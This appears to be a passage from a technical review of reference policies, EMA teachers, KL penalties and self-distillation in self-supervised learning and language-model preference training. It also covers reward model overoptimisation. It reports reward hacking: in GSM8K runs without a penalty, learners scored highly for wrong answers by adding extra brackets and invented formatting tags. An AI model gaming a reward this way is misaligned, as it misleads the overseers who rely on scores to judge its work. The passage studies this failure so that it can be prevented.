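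SimCLR prevents collapse by pushing the outputs for different images apart, so it doesn't need an averaged teacher to do so. When Grill and colleagues added one anyway, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 70.7%. This is better evidence that steadier targets help even when they aren't needed to prevent collapse.

#### Keeping the teacher's age constant

The best update rate depends on the batch size, the number of images in each training step. If the batch is eight times larger and the update rate stays the same, the teacher lags behind the student by eight times as many images.

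Busbridge, Ramapuram and colleagues (2023), in *How to Scale Your EMA*, give a rule to correct this. One large step should leave the same share of the old teacher as the ordinary steps it replaces. If the batch grows by a factor $k$, the update rate should change from $\tau$ to

$$\tau' = 1 - (1-\tau)^k$$

An averaging rate of 0.01 becomes about 0.077 when the batch is eight times larger. The trainer also has to rescale the learning rate. Busbridge and colleagues prove that the large-batch run follows the original more and more closely as the learning rate approaches zero.

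They tested the rule on BYOL with a *vision transformer*, a network that divides an image into square patches. The ordinary batch size was 4,096 images. By applying the rule and waiting until epoch 60 to switch to larger batches, they trained at a batch size of 24,576 without losing accuracy. At 32,768, accuracy fell by 1.6% with the rule and by 44.56% without it.

The rule matters less when the averaged model does not affect training. In a speech-recognition test that used the averaged model only for evaluation, final performance was similar with and without the rule. When the averaged model generated the transcripts that the learner trained on, leaving out the rule produced more errors.

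### LeJEPA: no teacher at all

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, do without the teacher, the blocked gradient and the predictor. They prevent collapse with a second term in the loss, which pushes the outputs over a batch towards a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, this distribution minimises the average error on later tasks not known in advance.

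LeJEPA projects the outputs onto about 1,000 random directions, compares the values along each one with a standard bell curve, and draws new directions at the next step. Checking the full distribution would be hard because each output contains hundreds of numbers. A constant output would put all the values along each direction at a single point and receive a large penalty. LeJEPA also penalizes partial collapse, in which the outputs vary in only a few directions.

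Balestriero and LeCun report 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a large vision transformer, close to the 79.6% that BYOL reached with its best network in 2020. Their method also successfully trained about 50 network designs from eight families on a ten-category subset of ImageNet. Its loss had a rank correlation of about 85% with accuracy, whereas in SimSiam the lowest loss meant collapse. The method didn't need an averaged teacher to prevent collapse, though adding one slightly improved vision transformers.

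### Gram anchoring and local features

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights for a million steps. It learned to match an EMA teacher's outputs for whole images and to predict the teacher's outputs for hidden patches. Its image classification kept improving, but its segmentation (assigning every pixel to a category) got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level.

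Segmentation needs features that describe each patch separately. At 200,000 steps, a patch's features mostly resembled those of related patches nearby. By 600,000 steps, they also resembled those of many irrelevant patches. The EMA teacher didn't prevent this, because its features changed in the same way.

Siméoni and colleagues therefore added a second anchor late in training, a checkpoint saved before the decay. Their method, *Gram anchoring*, compares the similarities between patches instead of the features themselves. Let $X$ hold the learner's features for one image, with one row per patch and each row scaled to length 1, and let $X_{\text{a}}$ hold the checkpoint's. The added loss is

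$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \big\| X X^\top - X_{\text{a}} X_{\text{a}}^\top \big\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences over all pairs of patches. An image 256 pixels wide has 256 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and so 65,536 entries in each matrix. Rotating all the features together leaves every similarity unchanged, so the learner can still change its features as long as the same patches resemble one another.

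DINOv3 started Gram anchoring after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. The table shows results for segmentation on ADE20k and classification on ImageNet. The ADE20k score, out of 100, measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Gram anchor | ADE20k score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 88.2% |
| Checkpoint from step 200,000 | 53.6 | 88.0% |
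| The same checkpoint, with images at double resolution | 55.7 | 88.0% |
| Checkpoint from step 100,000, double resolution | 55.7 | 87.9% |

A checkpoint from step 1,000,000 worked less well as the anchor because its patch similarities had already decayed. This suggests that the anchor restores an ability the learner once had. But 2.1 of the 5.4 points gained came from extra information, because the anchor was given sharper images.

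Siméoni and colleagues also updated the second anchor, replacing it every 10,000 steps with the current EMA teacher. Gram anchoring had by then improved the teacher's patch similarities, and segmentation performance rose further after these replacements. *HERO* (2026), a model for tissue images in cancer research, instead uses a frozen checkpoint from step 200,000 as its anchor throughout 20,000 steps of extra training.

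Siméoni and colleagues also trained smaller networks with the finished model as a fixed teacher, and saw no decay in their patch features. This is only weak evidence that a moving teacher causes the decay, because most of these networks had 300 million weights or fewer, and the decay had appeared only in larger ones.

#### The choice of checkpoint

Whether Gram anchoring helps depends on what the anchor encodes. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, using networks of two sizes trained for 300 epochs. The Gram anchor came from either the learner's own checkpoint at epoch 250 or a separate model trained without the hidden-patch task. Gram anchoring began at epoch 260, and both versions refreshed the anchor from the current EMA teacher every ten epochs.

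To measure local features, the researchers enlarged a crop covering a tenth of an image and checked whether its patches matched patches from the right part of the original. In the smaller network, the hidden-patch task had lowered matching accuracy by about 17 points, to 24.8%. The learner's own checkpoint raised it to 30.1%, and the separate model to 40.8%. Accuracy at tracking objects in video rose from 55.5% to 57.6% with the checkpoint and 61.4% with the separate model.

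The results differed for the larger network, where using its own checkpoint as the anchor improved segmentation and object detection but made video tracking worse. The separate model made colour and texture easier to recover from the final features but lowered patch-matching accuracy. Weng and colleagues suggest that an anchor can stabilise a representation without supplying information that the anchor lacks. In the smaller network, about two thirds of the largest gain in patch matching came from using the separate model instead of an earlier copy of the learner.

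## Controlled comparisons of frozen, moving and absent reference policies

A learner's measured reward can keep rising long after its outputs have started to get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured both reward and output quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are too slow and costly to collect throughout training, so they used one large reward model, the *gold* model, in place of people. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on the gold model's preferences, then trained language models to earn reward from the proxies. As a language model moved away from the original, its proxy score kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell.

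With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original, the gold score in their reinforcement learning runs roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $b$ sets how much the proxy's errors cost later. The score peaks at $\ln d = a/b - 1$ and returns to its starting value at $\ln d = a/b$. The divergence at which the whole gain has vanished is therefore always about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. A learner whose quality peaks at 50 nats would be back where it began at about 370.

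A KL penalty to the frozen original made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given divergence the score was about the same as without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Their curve suggests a strict test for a moving reference, in which the learner must score better at the same distance from the original, not just move further along the same curve. Most experiments with moving references score the quality of summaries, chat replies or answers to questions, and few measure honesty, refusals or other values.

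### Moving the reference on stored preferences

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs no reward model. It trains on stored pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which the judge preferred. Let $m$ be the log-odds that the learner gives the preferred reply over the rejected one, and $m_{\text{ref}}$ the log-odds under the reference. The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

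and its gradient pushes $m$ upwards with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}}))$. This strength is $\beta/2$ when learner and reference agree. It falls to about a tenth of that once $\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}})$ reaches 3. Xu and colleagues show that under a frozen reference the log-odds never stop growing, but they grow only with the logarithm of training time.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that this fading gradient causes harm. DPO often lowers the probability of both stored replies, which shifts probability to replies outside the data, and a weak gradient may be unable to reverse the shift. Refreshing the reference sets $m_{\text{ref}}$ equal to $m$ and restores the gradient to full strength. In 100 runs of a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data. An EMA reference and a reference refreshed every eight steps both lowered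 the probability of those sequences.

They then trained Pythia language models with 2.8 to 12 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations. GPT-4 compared the outputs on 500 test prompts. For the smallest model, EMA references worked best with update rates of 0.5 to 0.6, and refreshing the reference every 512 steps gave a statistically significant improvement on both tasks. For the 6.9-billion-weight model, moving the reference raised the win rate on summaries by 8.4% for DPO, and by 14.3% for IPO and 15% for KTO, two related methods.

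In the stricter comparison, at equal KL divergence from the original model, their models with moving references also scored higher on coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness across 150 provocative prompts. This is one of the few comparisons that touch on values, because it includes harmlessness, although GPT-4 assigned all the scores.

An update rate of 0.6 gives the reference an average age of less than two steps, so it follows the learner closely. The gradient weight on each pair then stays near $\beta/2$, and the log-odds can grow steadily where a frozen reference would have slowed them. Moving the reference therefore acts partly like a higher learning rate on pairs the learner already ranks correctly, so the reference's own effect is hard to isolate.

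### Moving averages in reinforcement learning

Zhang and Ba separated two changes more clearly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, to answer questions with a search engine. For training they used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares the rewards of several replies to the same prompt. They first replaced the frozen reference with an EMA anchor, then changed how they estimated the KL penalty. Their *top-k* estimator computes the divergence exactly over the most likely tokens (32 in the main tests) and samples only from the rest. The table gives average accuracy on seven question sets.

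| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| Frozen reference, sampled KL | 31.2% |
| EMA anchor, sampled KL | 34.8% |
| EMA anchor, top-k KL | 36.4% |
| EMA anchor, top-k KL with the two policies swapped | 42.3% |

The anchor alone added 3.6 points, and switching to the top-k estimator added another 7.5. The anchor's benefit varied between question sets, from 6.6 points on Bamboogle to 0.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. With the top-k estimator in place, an EMA anchor still beat a frozen one. The best setting mixed 1% of the learner's weights into the anchor every ten steps, so the weights in the anchor were about 1,000 steps old on average.

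In mathematics, the evidence for the anchor is less clear. Zhang and Ba's full method raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% under GRPO to 53.9%. Its average over six tests rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. Zhang and Ba attribute the OlympiadBench gain to both changes in their abstract, but to the anchor in their experimental section. The model also did better when given 16 attempts at each problem, so training had not simply concentrated its probability on fewer solutions.

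In these experiments, training without the penalty worked worse than training with either kind of anchor. Zhang and Ba needed a small positive β of 0.001 to prevent collapse when they trained all the weights.

#### Moving the learner back

Some methods also return the learner part of the way to its starting weights. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) trains several policies with EMA anchors, merges their weights, and then applies this step to the merged policy. Ramé and colleagues reported better models in tests on Google's Gemma, but a gain from the whole procedure can't be assigned to the anchor.

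When Zhang and Ba ran WARP on their search task, it scored 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for a frozen reference. They attribute the low score to WARP's *sequence-level* penalty, which penalizes each token for the divergence of every token after it, while a *token-level* penalty counts only the token's own divergence. The two penalties differ greatly over long chains of reasoning. But WARP as published also differs from their method in its merging steps, so the low score is weak evidence about the KL term and weaker evidence about EMA anchors.

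In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023), Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues periodically reset the learner to a moving average of its weights, which they never use as a reference. The average starts at the original weights and follows the learner for a fixed number of steps. The trainer then replaces the learner with the average, returns the average to the original weights, and begins again. Noukhovitch and colleagues reported higher reward with less drift in translation, in writing positive film reviews, and in technical question answering with LLaMA-7B.

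Repeated resets of this kind can limit drift. Suppose the learner moves the same distance in every cycle, and the average ends each cycle as half original and half learner. Each reset then halves the learner's distance from the original. The restart points approach a distance of one cycle's movement from the original but never pass it, whereas copying the learner into the reference sets no such limit.

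### Reference resets against a weaker penalty

The most direct test of reference resets comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who trained four small models to summarise Reddit posts. They replaced human judges with a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained a proxy reward model on 278,496 of the gold model's preferences and kept it fixed during reinforcement learning. They usually refreshed the reference every 200 steps, and they tuned β separately for frozen and refreshed references. The table shows how often the gold model scored the learner's summary higher than the one in the dataset.

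| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| DPO, frozen reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, moving reference | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, frozen reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets added between 8 and 16 points for three of the models and made no real difference for the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. DPO gained little or nothing from a moving reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues did find a large gain for DPO, but they used a different judge, and the gain was on summaries with a bigger model.

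In theory, $k$ converged rounds with resets lead to the same policy as a frozen reference with β divided by $k$. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tried a range of lower β values with a frozen reference on Pythia 1B. None reached the gold scores that resets achieved at comparable divergences from the original. In one pairing, they set β to 0.06 with a frozen reference and 0.3 with resets. By step 1,200, the proxy rewards were similar, as theory predicts, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets.

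They also kept the reference frozen and divided β by the round number, so that each round had the same theoretical optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This worked better than a constant β but worse than resets.

The gap is surprising because the two objectives are almost the same. If the previous rounds converged perfectly, the reset objective in round $i$ is exactly $i$ times the scheduled one, plus a constant. Multiplying an objective by $i$ doesn't change its best policy, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels the change in gradient size. The advantage of resets must therefore come from something the exact formula omits, such as rounds that stop before convergence. A refreshed reference is the policy that training actually reached, and Ackermann and colleagues suggest that staying near it keeps the learner where the reward model is accurate.

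#### The flatness explanation

Their fuller explanation is about how the reward changes with small changes to the learner's weights. A reward model's mistakes may create narrow peaks, where a small change in the reply changes the score a lot. On a broad plateau, similar replies earn similar scores. If real quality changes only gradually between similar replies, a narrow peak is probably an error.

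Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose the true reward of two replies within distance $\delta$ can differ by at most $L\delta$, but the proxy's scores for them differ by more than some larger number $K$. If a fraction $P$ of the pairs that the learner produces are like this, the proxy's error in predicting preferences exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\, P$$

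With $K = 3$, $L\delta = 1$ and $P = 0.1$, the excess is at least 0.01 nats. The argument connecting flat regions of the weights to fewer such pairs assumes continuous actions with bell-shaped noise. Language models choose discrete tokens, and there is no agreed measure of distance between replies, so the theory is more a motivation for the experiments than an explanation of their results.

During training with resets, the gradient grew at the start of each round, while the reward rose quickly, and shrank after the reward levelled off. The reward also became less sensitive to random changes in the weights, and the proxy agreed better with the gold model on the learner's replies. Longer rounds gave a better trade-off between gold reward and divergence, as the explanation predicts. But these quantities changed together, so the results don't show that flatness caused the improvement.

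#### Removing the reference

*Gradient regularisation* tests the idea more directly by penalising steepness and dropping the reference altogether. The learner maximises

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\big\|^2$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the second term, the trainer computes a gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. This raised the time for a weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one test, but generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

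Ackermann and colleagues compared all four options on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano provided the preferences and judged the results against the dataset's replies.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Frozen reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
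| Gradient regularisation, no reference | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Here resets had no consistent advantage over a frozen reference. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process twice more for the 1.5-billion-weight model, with new original models and reward models. The frozen reference did better in two of the three runs, by 0.5 and 2.8 points. Resets did better by 3.9 points in the other, where the reward model was most accurate. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that resets depend on a good reward model.

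A penalty's value also depends on how easily the learner can fool the reward. Ackermann and colleagues rewarded correct answers in two ways on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One reward checked the answer with a fixed rule, and the other used a small language model as the judge. Both also gave some credit for correct formatting.

| Reward and learner | No penalty | Frozen reference | Gradient regularisation |
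|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the fixed rule, the smaller learner did better without a frozen reference. With the judge, removing the penalty ruined the larger learner, whose accuracy had been 37.5% before training. Learners without a penalty earned high scores for wrong answers by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Both the reference and gradient regularisation prevented the worst of this, but gradient regularisation left the learner more accurate.

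These results show that an older copy isn't the only protection against a faulty reward, but they don't establish that resets work by finding flat regions, since resets and gradient regularisation could help for different reasons. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could make things worse if the reward model has a broad plateau of wrong answers, though they haven't seen this happen. They didn't tune β for the GSM8K runs, so a better setting might narrow the gap.

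### Continuing or starting again

Developers often repeat the cycle of collecting preferences, training a reward model and training a policy. They can start each round from the latest policy or the original one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that returning to the original was the most robust choice.

The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million weights, trained on AlpacaFarm for four rounds of 6,000 steps each. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion weights supplied new preferences on 1,000 prompts. Most proxy reward models had 70 million weights, and most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

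In the first round, the gold score fell sharply once the learner's divergence from the original passed about 200 nats, and it ended below zero. Later rounds that restarted from the original stayed above zero even at high divergences. Training the reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

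Policies that continued from the previous round did worst. They overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. By then their outputs varied less, so training had fewer alternatives to learn from. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights. Blending improved scores steadily, but they stayed below those from restarting from the original policy, and the seeds that had overoptimised most didn't recover. Blending worked considerably better with a larger reward model.

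In the blended runs, the reference for the KL penalty moved along with the starting weights. But the penalty can have had little effect, because β was 0.0001. A learner 200 nats from its reference would lose only 0.02 units of reward. The experiment therefore mostly tests which weights training should start from, and provides less evidence about which copy the penalty should use as its reference.

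#### Why resets help in one experiment and hurt in another

These findings are compatible with reference resets working on summaries, because a reset preserves the learner's changes, whether good or bad. Ackermann and colleagues used a much larger set of preferences, short rounds, and β values of 0.2 to 0.4. The β values are not directly comparable, because rewards differ in scale and programs average the KL term differently. Their learner's reward had levelled off by the time they copied it, but the reward model had also become more accurate on the learner's replies. Wolf and colleagues trained weak reward models on little data and continued each round long after quality had peaked, so copying the policy made a damaged model the new starting point.

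The alternatives also differed. Restarting from the original policy would repeat the first round if the reward model were fixed, but when each round has a better reward model, a restart discards the errors that the policy learned from the old one and still benefits from all the preferences collected since. Wolf and colleagues compared gold scores across a wide range of divergences, including the region where training fails, while the summary table by Ackermann and colleagues compares win rates for tuned runs.

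A trainer who can check true quality could refresh the reference only while quality is rising, and go back to an earlier copy when it falls. The trainer can't use proxy reward to make that choice, because it keeps rising whether true quality rises or falls.

### When the gradient doesn't match the penalty

A comparison of references also assumes that the program applies the penalty its authors describe. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that common programs often don't. The usual estimators take one sampled token and the ratio $\rho$ of its probability under the reference to its probability under the learner. Two of them are

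$$K_1 = -\ln \rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln \rho$$

Both estimates equal the KL divergence on average, and $K_3$ usually varies less between samples. But training uses the gradient, and a correct average value doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward, which makes replies with high estimates less likely, or it can add the estimate to the loss and differentiate the formula for the sampled token. The second method ignores that changing the weights also changes which tokens the learner samples.

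In this example, the reference gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and the learner gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The learner's only weight is the log-odds. The true KL gradient pulls the log-odds back towards the reference with a strength of 0.198. The table shows the average pull from each combination in this example, next to what Shah and colleagues saw in language model training.

| Estimator | Where it goes | Pull in the example | Language model training |
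|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Reward | 0.198 | Stable |
| $K_1$ | Loss | 0 | Unstable |
| $K_3$ | Reward | −0.202 | Collapsed |
| $K_3$ | Loss | 0.400 | Stable |

With $K_1$ in the loss, the penalty adds only noise. With $K_3$ in the reward, it pushes the learner away from the reference. With $K_3$ in the loss, as in the usual form of GRPO, it gives the gradient of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. This still pulls the learner towards the reference, which may be why training stays stable.

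Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems and found that unbiased gradients gave better results on both mathematics and other kinds of task. Zhang and Ba, by contrast, argue that the exact gradient for a whole reply is unsuitable for long reasoning. They apply the penalty token by token and correct $K_3$ with an extra factor that always equals 1 but supplies the missing part of the gradient. In their search experiments, the swapped divergence beat the usual one by almost six points unless they added a term to keep the outputs varied. A mathematically correct gradient is therefore not always the most useful one, but a trainer needs to know which divergence they are using.

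This affects the comparison between resets and a lower β, because Ackermann and colleagues put the standard estimate from a public training library in the loss. If that estimate is $K_3$, as is usual for GRPO, the two methods no longer have the same theoretical optimum. In the earlier example, the original model gives an answer once in 1,000 attempts. Under the swapped divergence, four converged rounds at β = 1 raise that answer's probability to 65%, while a single run at β = 1/4 raises it to 75%. This could explain some of the difference between resets and a weaker penalty, even if flatness plays no role.

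### Which model serves as the reference

The choice of the original model also matters. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one (*distillation*), then use the small model as both the starting point and the reference for preference training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues that preference training should come first. A distilled model keeps the large model's common behaviours but tends to lose its rare ones, and a KL penalty makes the lost behaviours hard to recover.

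If distillation lowers the probability of a desired reply from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the divergence for a learner that gives that reply half the time rises from 2.8 to 6.2 nats. The reply will also rarely appear among the learner's samples, so training can seldom reward it.

Cha and Cho expect a similar failure in DPO because its gradient can fade before the learner has changed its preference. The gradient fades more when β is larger. Suppose the reference makes the preferred reply a thousandth as likely as the rejected one. By the time the learner gives both replies equal probability, the $\sigma$ factor in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001 at β = 1, but only to 0.33 at β = 0.1. A weak penalty (small β) largely avoids the problem, and refreshing the reference would restore the gradient.

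The first test of the argument used a distribution with eight separate clusters. A broad model covered six of them and a distilled model covered three or four. The task was to move probability to one chosen cluster. Before training began, the broad model produced points in the high-reward region far more often than the distilled model did. In language models from the SmolLM2 family, preference training before distillation also gave higher rewards and less variation between runs than preference training after it.

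These experiments change the learner's starting weights and its reference at the same time. A distilled learner might fail because its reference penalises the missing behaviour, or because it can't produce that behaviour often enough to learn from it. Training the distilled learner with the large model as its reference would help separate these causes. If the learner still failed, a better reference would not be enough, and the trainer would have to supply examples of the missing behaviour.

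## When a self-teacher should move: experiments with language models

A language model that fails a problem can often work through it correctly once its prompt includes the solution. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the trainer gives the solution only to a copy of the learner, called the self-teacher, and trains the learner to match the copy's predictions. At the start, the self-teacher has the same skill as the learner but more information.

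### Scoring the learner's own answers

Robert and Qader break one version of the method, OPSD, into these steps:

1. The learner writes an answer from the problem alone, up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The self-teacher gets the problem, a reference solution, an instruction to reason in its own way, and then the learner's answer. It writes nothing. At each position in the answer, it gives a probability to every possible next token, about 150,000 of them.
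3. The trainer computes the KL divergence between these probabilities and the learner's at the same position, then averages over the answer.
4. The update changes the learner's weights and leaves the self-teacher's alone.

If $c$ is the extra information, $y$ the learner's answer and $|y|$ its length, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_{\text{a}}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<n}) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)$$

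Suppose the learner has written "3 × 4 =" and gives "12" a probability of 0.6, while the self-teacher gives it 0.95. The gradient raises the learner's score for "12" in proportion to the gap, 0.35, and lowers the scores of tokens to which the learner gives a higher probability than the self-teacher does. The method is "on-policy" because the learner trains on its own text, including its mistakes.

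GRPO gives a 1,000-token answer a single reward, while a self-teacher gives it 1,000 targets, one per token. Each training step takes longer with a self-teacher, though. Robert and Qader cite a measurement of 20.6 seconds per step, compared with 11.2 for GRPO, on an 8-billion-weight model.

OPSD keeps its self-teacher frozen. SDPO, which appeared within days of OPSD, gives its self-teacher feedback, such as the error message from running the learner's code. That self-teacher is either an EMA anchor or a blend of the learner with the original. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDFT, which gives the self-teacher an expert's demonstration. In the paper's tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right call to a software tool 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% with one. After SDFT, it reached 70.6% without a demonstration,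 compared with 63.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

### Why the schedule matters more than in a penalty

A reference policy only keeps the learner from drifting too far, but a self-teacher also determines what the learner is trained toward. If the teacher is frozen, the learner can at best answer as the original model would when shown the solution. If the teacher is updated and picks up a bad habit from the learner, no term in the loss counteracts it, and the learner is trained toward that habit at every token.

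The effects of refreshing a self-teacher add up like those of resetting a reference model. If seeing the solution always adds the same amount to the teacher's log-odds of a good next step, the learner gains that amount once from a frozen teacher and again each time the teacher is refreshed. Any side effects of seeing the solution accumulate in the same way.

Shenfeld and colleagues connect the method to rewards in a similar way. They treat $\ln \pi(y \mid x, c) - \ln \pi_k(y \mid x)$ as the reward for a reply, where $\pi_k$ is the current learner. They assume that the model given a demonstration $c$ approximates the best policy for a KL-penalised step away from $\pi_k$. Like a trust region, the KL penalty limits how far the learner moves in each step but not how far it moves in total.

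If the self-teacher uses the newest weights, training can also end in a useless solution. The loss is zero whenever the teacher's extra information doesn't change the output. This happens when the model has mastered the problem, but also when it writes the same text for every prompt, a failure similar to the constant outputs that BYOL and SimSiam have to avoid.

### Results in favour of a moving self-teacher

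Shenfeld and colleagues compared three kinds of self-teacher. When the self-teacher remained the original model, training was stable but ended with lower accuracy, because the self-teacher never acquired what the learner had learned. When it used the learner's newest weights, small random changes in token probabilities fed back into the targets and grew until training diverged. An EMA self-teacher, tested at update rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, did best.

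*It Takes Two* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 4-billion-weight model that learns when it is appropriate to share personal information. Its main runs used an update rate of 0.001. At that rate, the original weights still make up 90% of the anchor after 100 steps, so an EMA self-teacher can be nearly frozen.

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the largest gain from moving the self-teacher, in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,717 mathematics problems with solutions and tested it on 120 competition problems, with 12 attempts at each. Ninety of the test problems came from AIME, an American school competition. They switched off Qwen3's "thinking mode", in which it reasons at length before answering. Before this training, the model scored 19.5%.

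| Self-teacher | Accuracy at step 50 | Best checkpoint up to step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| Refreshed every 30 steps | 49.2% | 60.0% |
| Refreshed every 20 steps | 57.6% | 63.3% |
| Refreshed every 10 steps | 60.8% | 63.5% |
| EMA, update rate 0.3 | 60.7% | 65.0% |
| EMA, update rate 0.5 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| EMA, update rate 0.7 | 62.8% | 65.4% |
| Newest weights | 61.3% | 66.0% |

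Every moving self-teacher beat the frozen one by at least 19 points. The differences among the moving ones are small, and Yin and colleagues ran each schedule only once. These runs also trained the learner on shorter rewrites of its own correct answers. Without the rewrites, the learner reached 48.0% with the frozen self-teacher and 65.8% with a self-teacher that used the learner's newest weights.

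Much of the gain seems to come from restoring the long reasoning that the model already used in thinking mode. With that mode on, the untrained model scored 62.1%, using about 18,100 tokens per answer. Training with thinking mode off lengthened the average answer from 3,900 tokens to 17,600. A frozen self-teacher was a poor guide to this behaviour. Yin and colleagues tested it on a fixed set of wrong answers and found that it gave a 94.5% probability to stopping at the end of them. Where a self-correction had begun, it gave only 22.0% to the word that marked the correction, such as "Wait".

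When the self-teacher moved with the learner, the self-teacher's probability of stopping fell from 90.4% to 41.3% over 200 steps, and its probability for the correcting words rose from 32.8% to 77.4%. So the self-teacher picked up the habit from the learner and then reinforced it.

### When confidence feeds back

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found the opposite with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that already reasons at length. They first examined how the extra information changes the model's writing by counting ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", in its responses to 100 problems that it could solve only sometimes.

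| Given to the model with the problem | Correct | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote earlier with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model often needs to question its reasoning when it solves a problem without help, but rarely when it has the solution. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written with the full solution, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written without help lowered accuracy only to 51.0%.

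On-policy self-distillation had a similar effect. With a frozen self-teacher and full solutions, accuracy on the same test fell by about 40%. An EMA self-teacher with an update rate of 0.05 shortened the answers further and lowered accuracy more. Kim and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a more confident learner becomes a more confident self-teacher. To test whether the lack of expressed doubt was a cause, they penalised the ten words during ordinary GRPO training. That also shortened the answers and lowered accuracy, though by less.

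In the table, the full solution lowers the share of doubt words from 1.4% of tokens to 0.47%, a factor of three. A learner that matched a frozen self-teacher would make this reduction only once. If every refresh of the self-teacher repeated it, the loop would make doubt words 27 times rarer after three converged rounds. A frozen self-teacher also did best in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), where an update rate of 0.05 severely damaged both safety and general ability.

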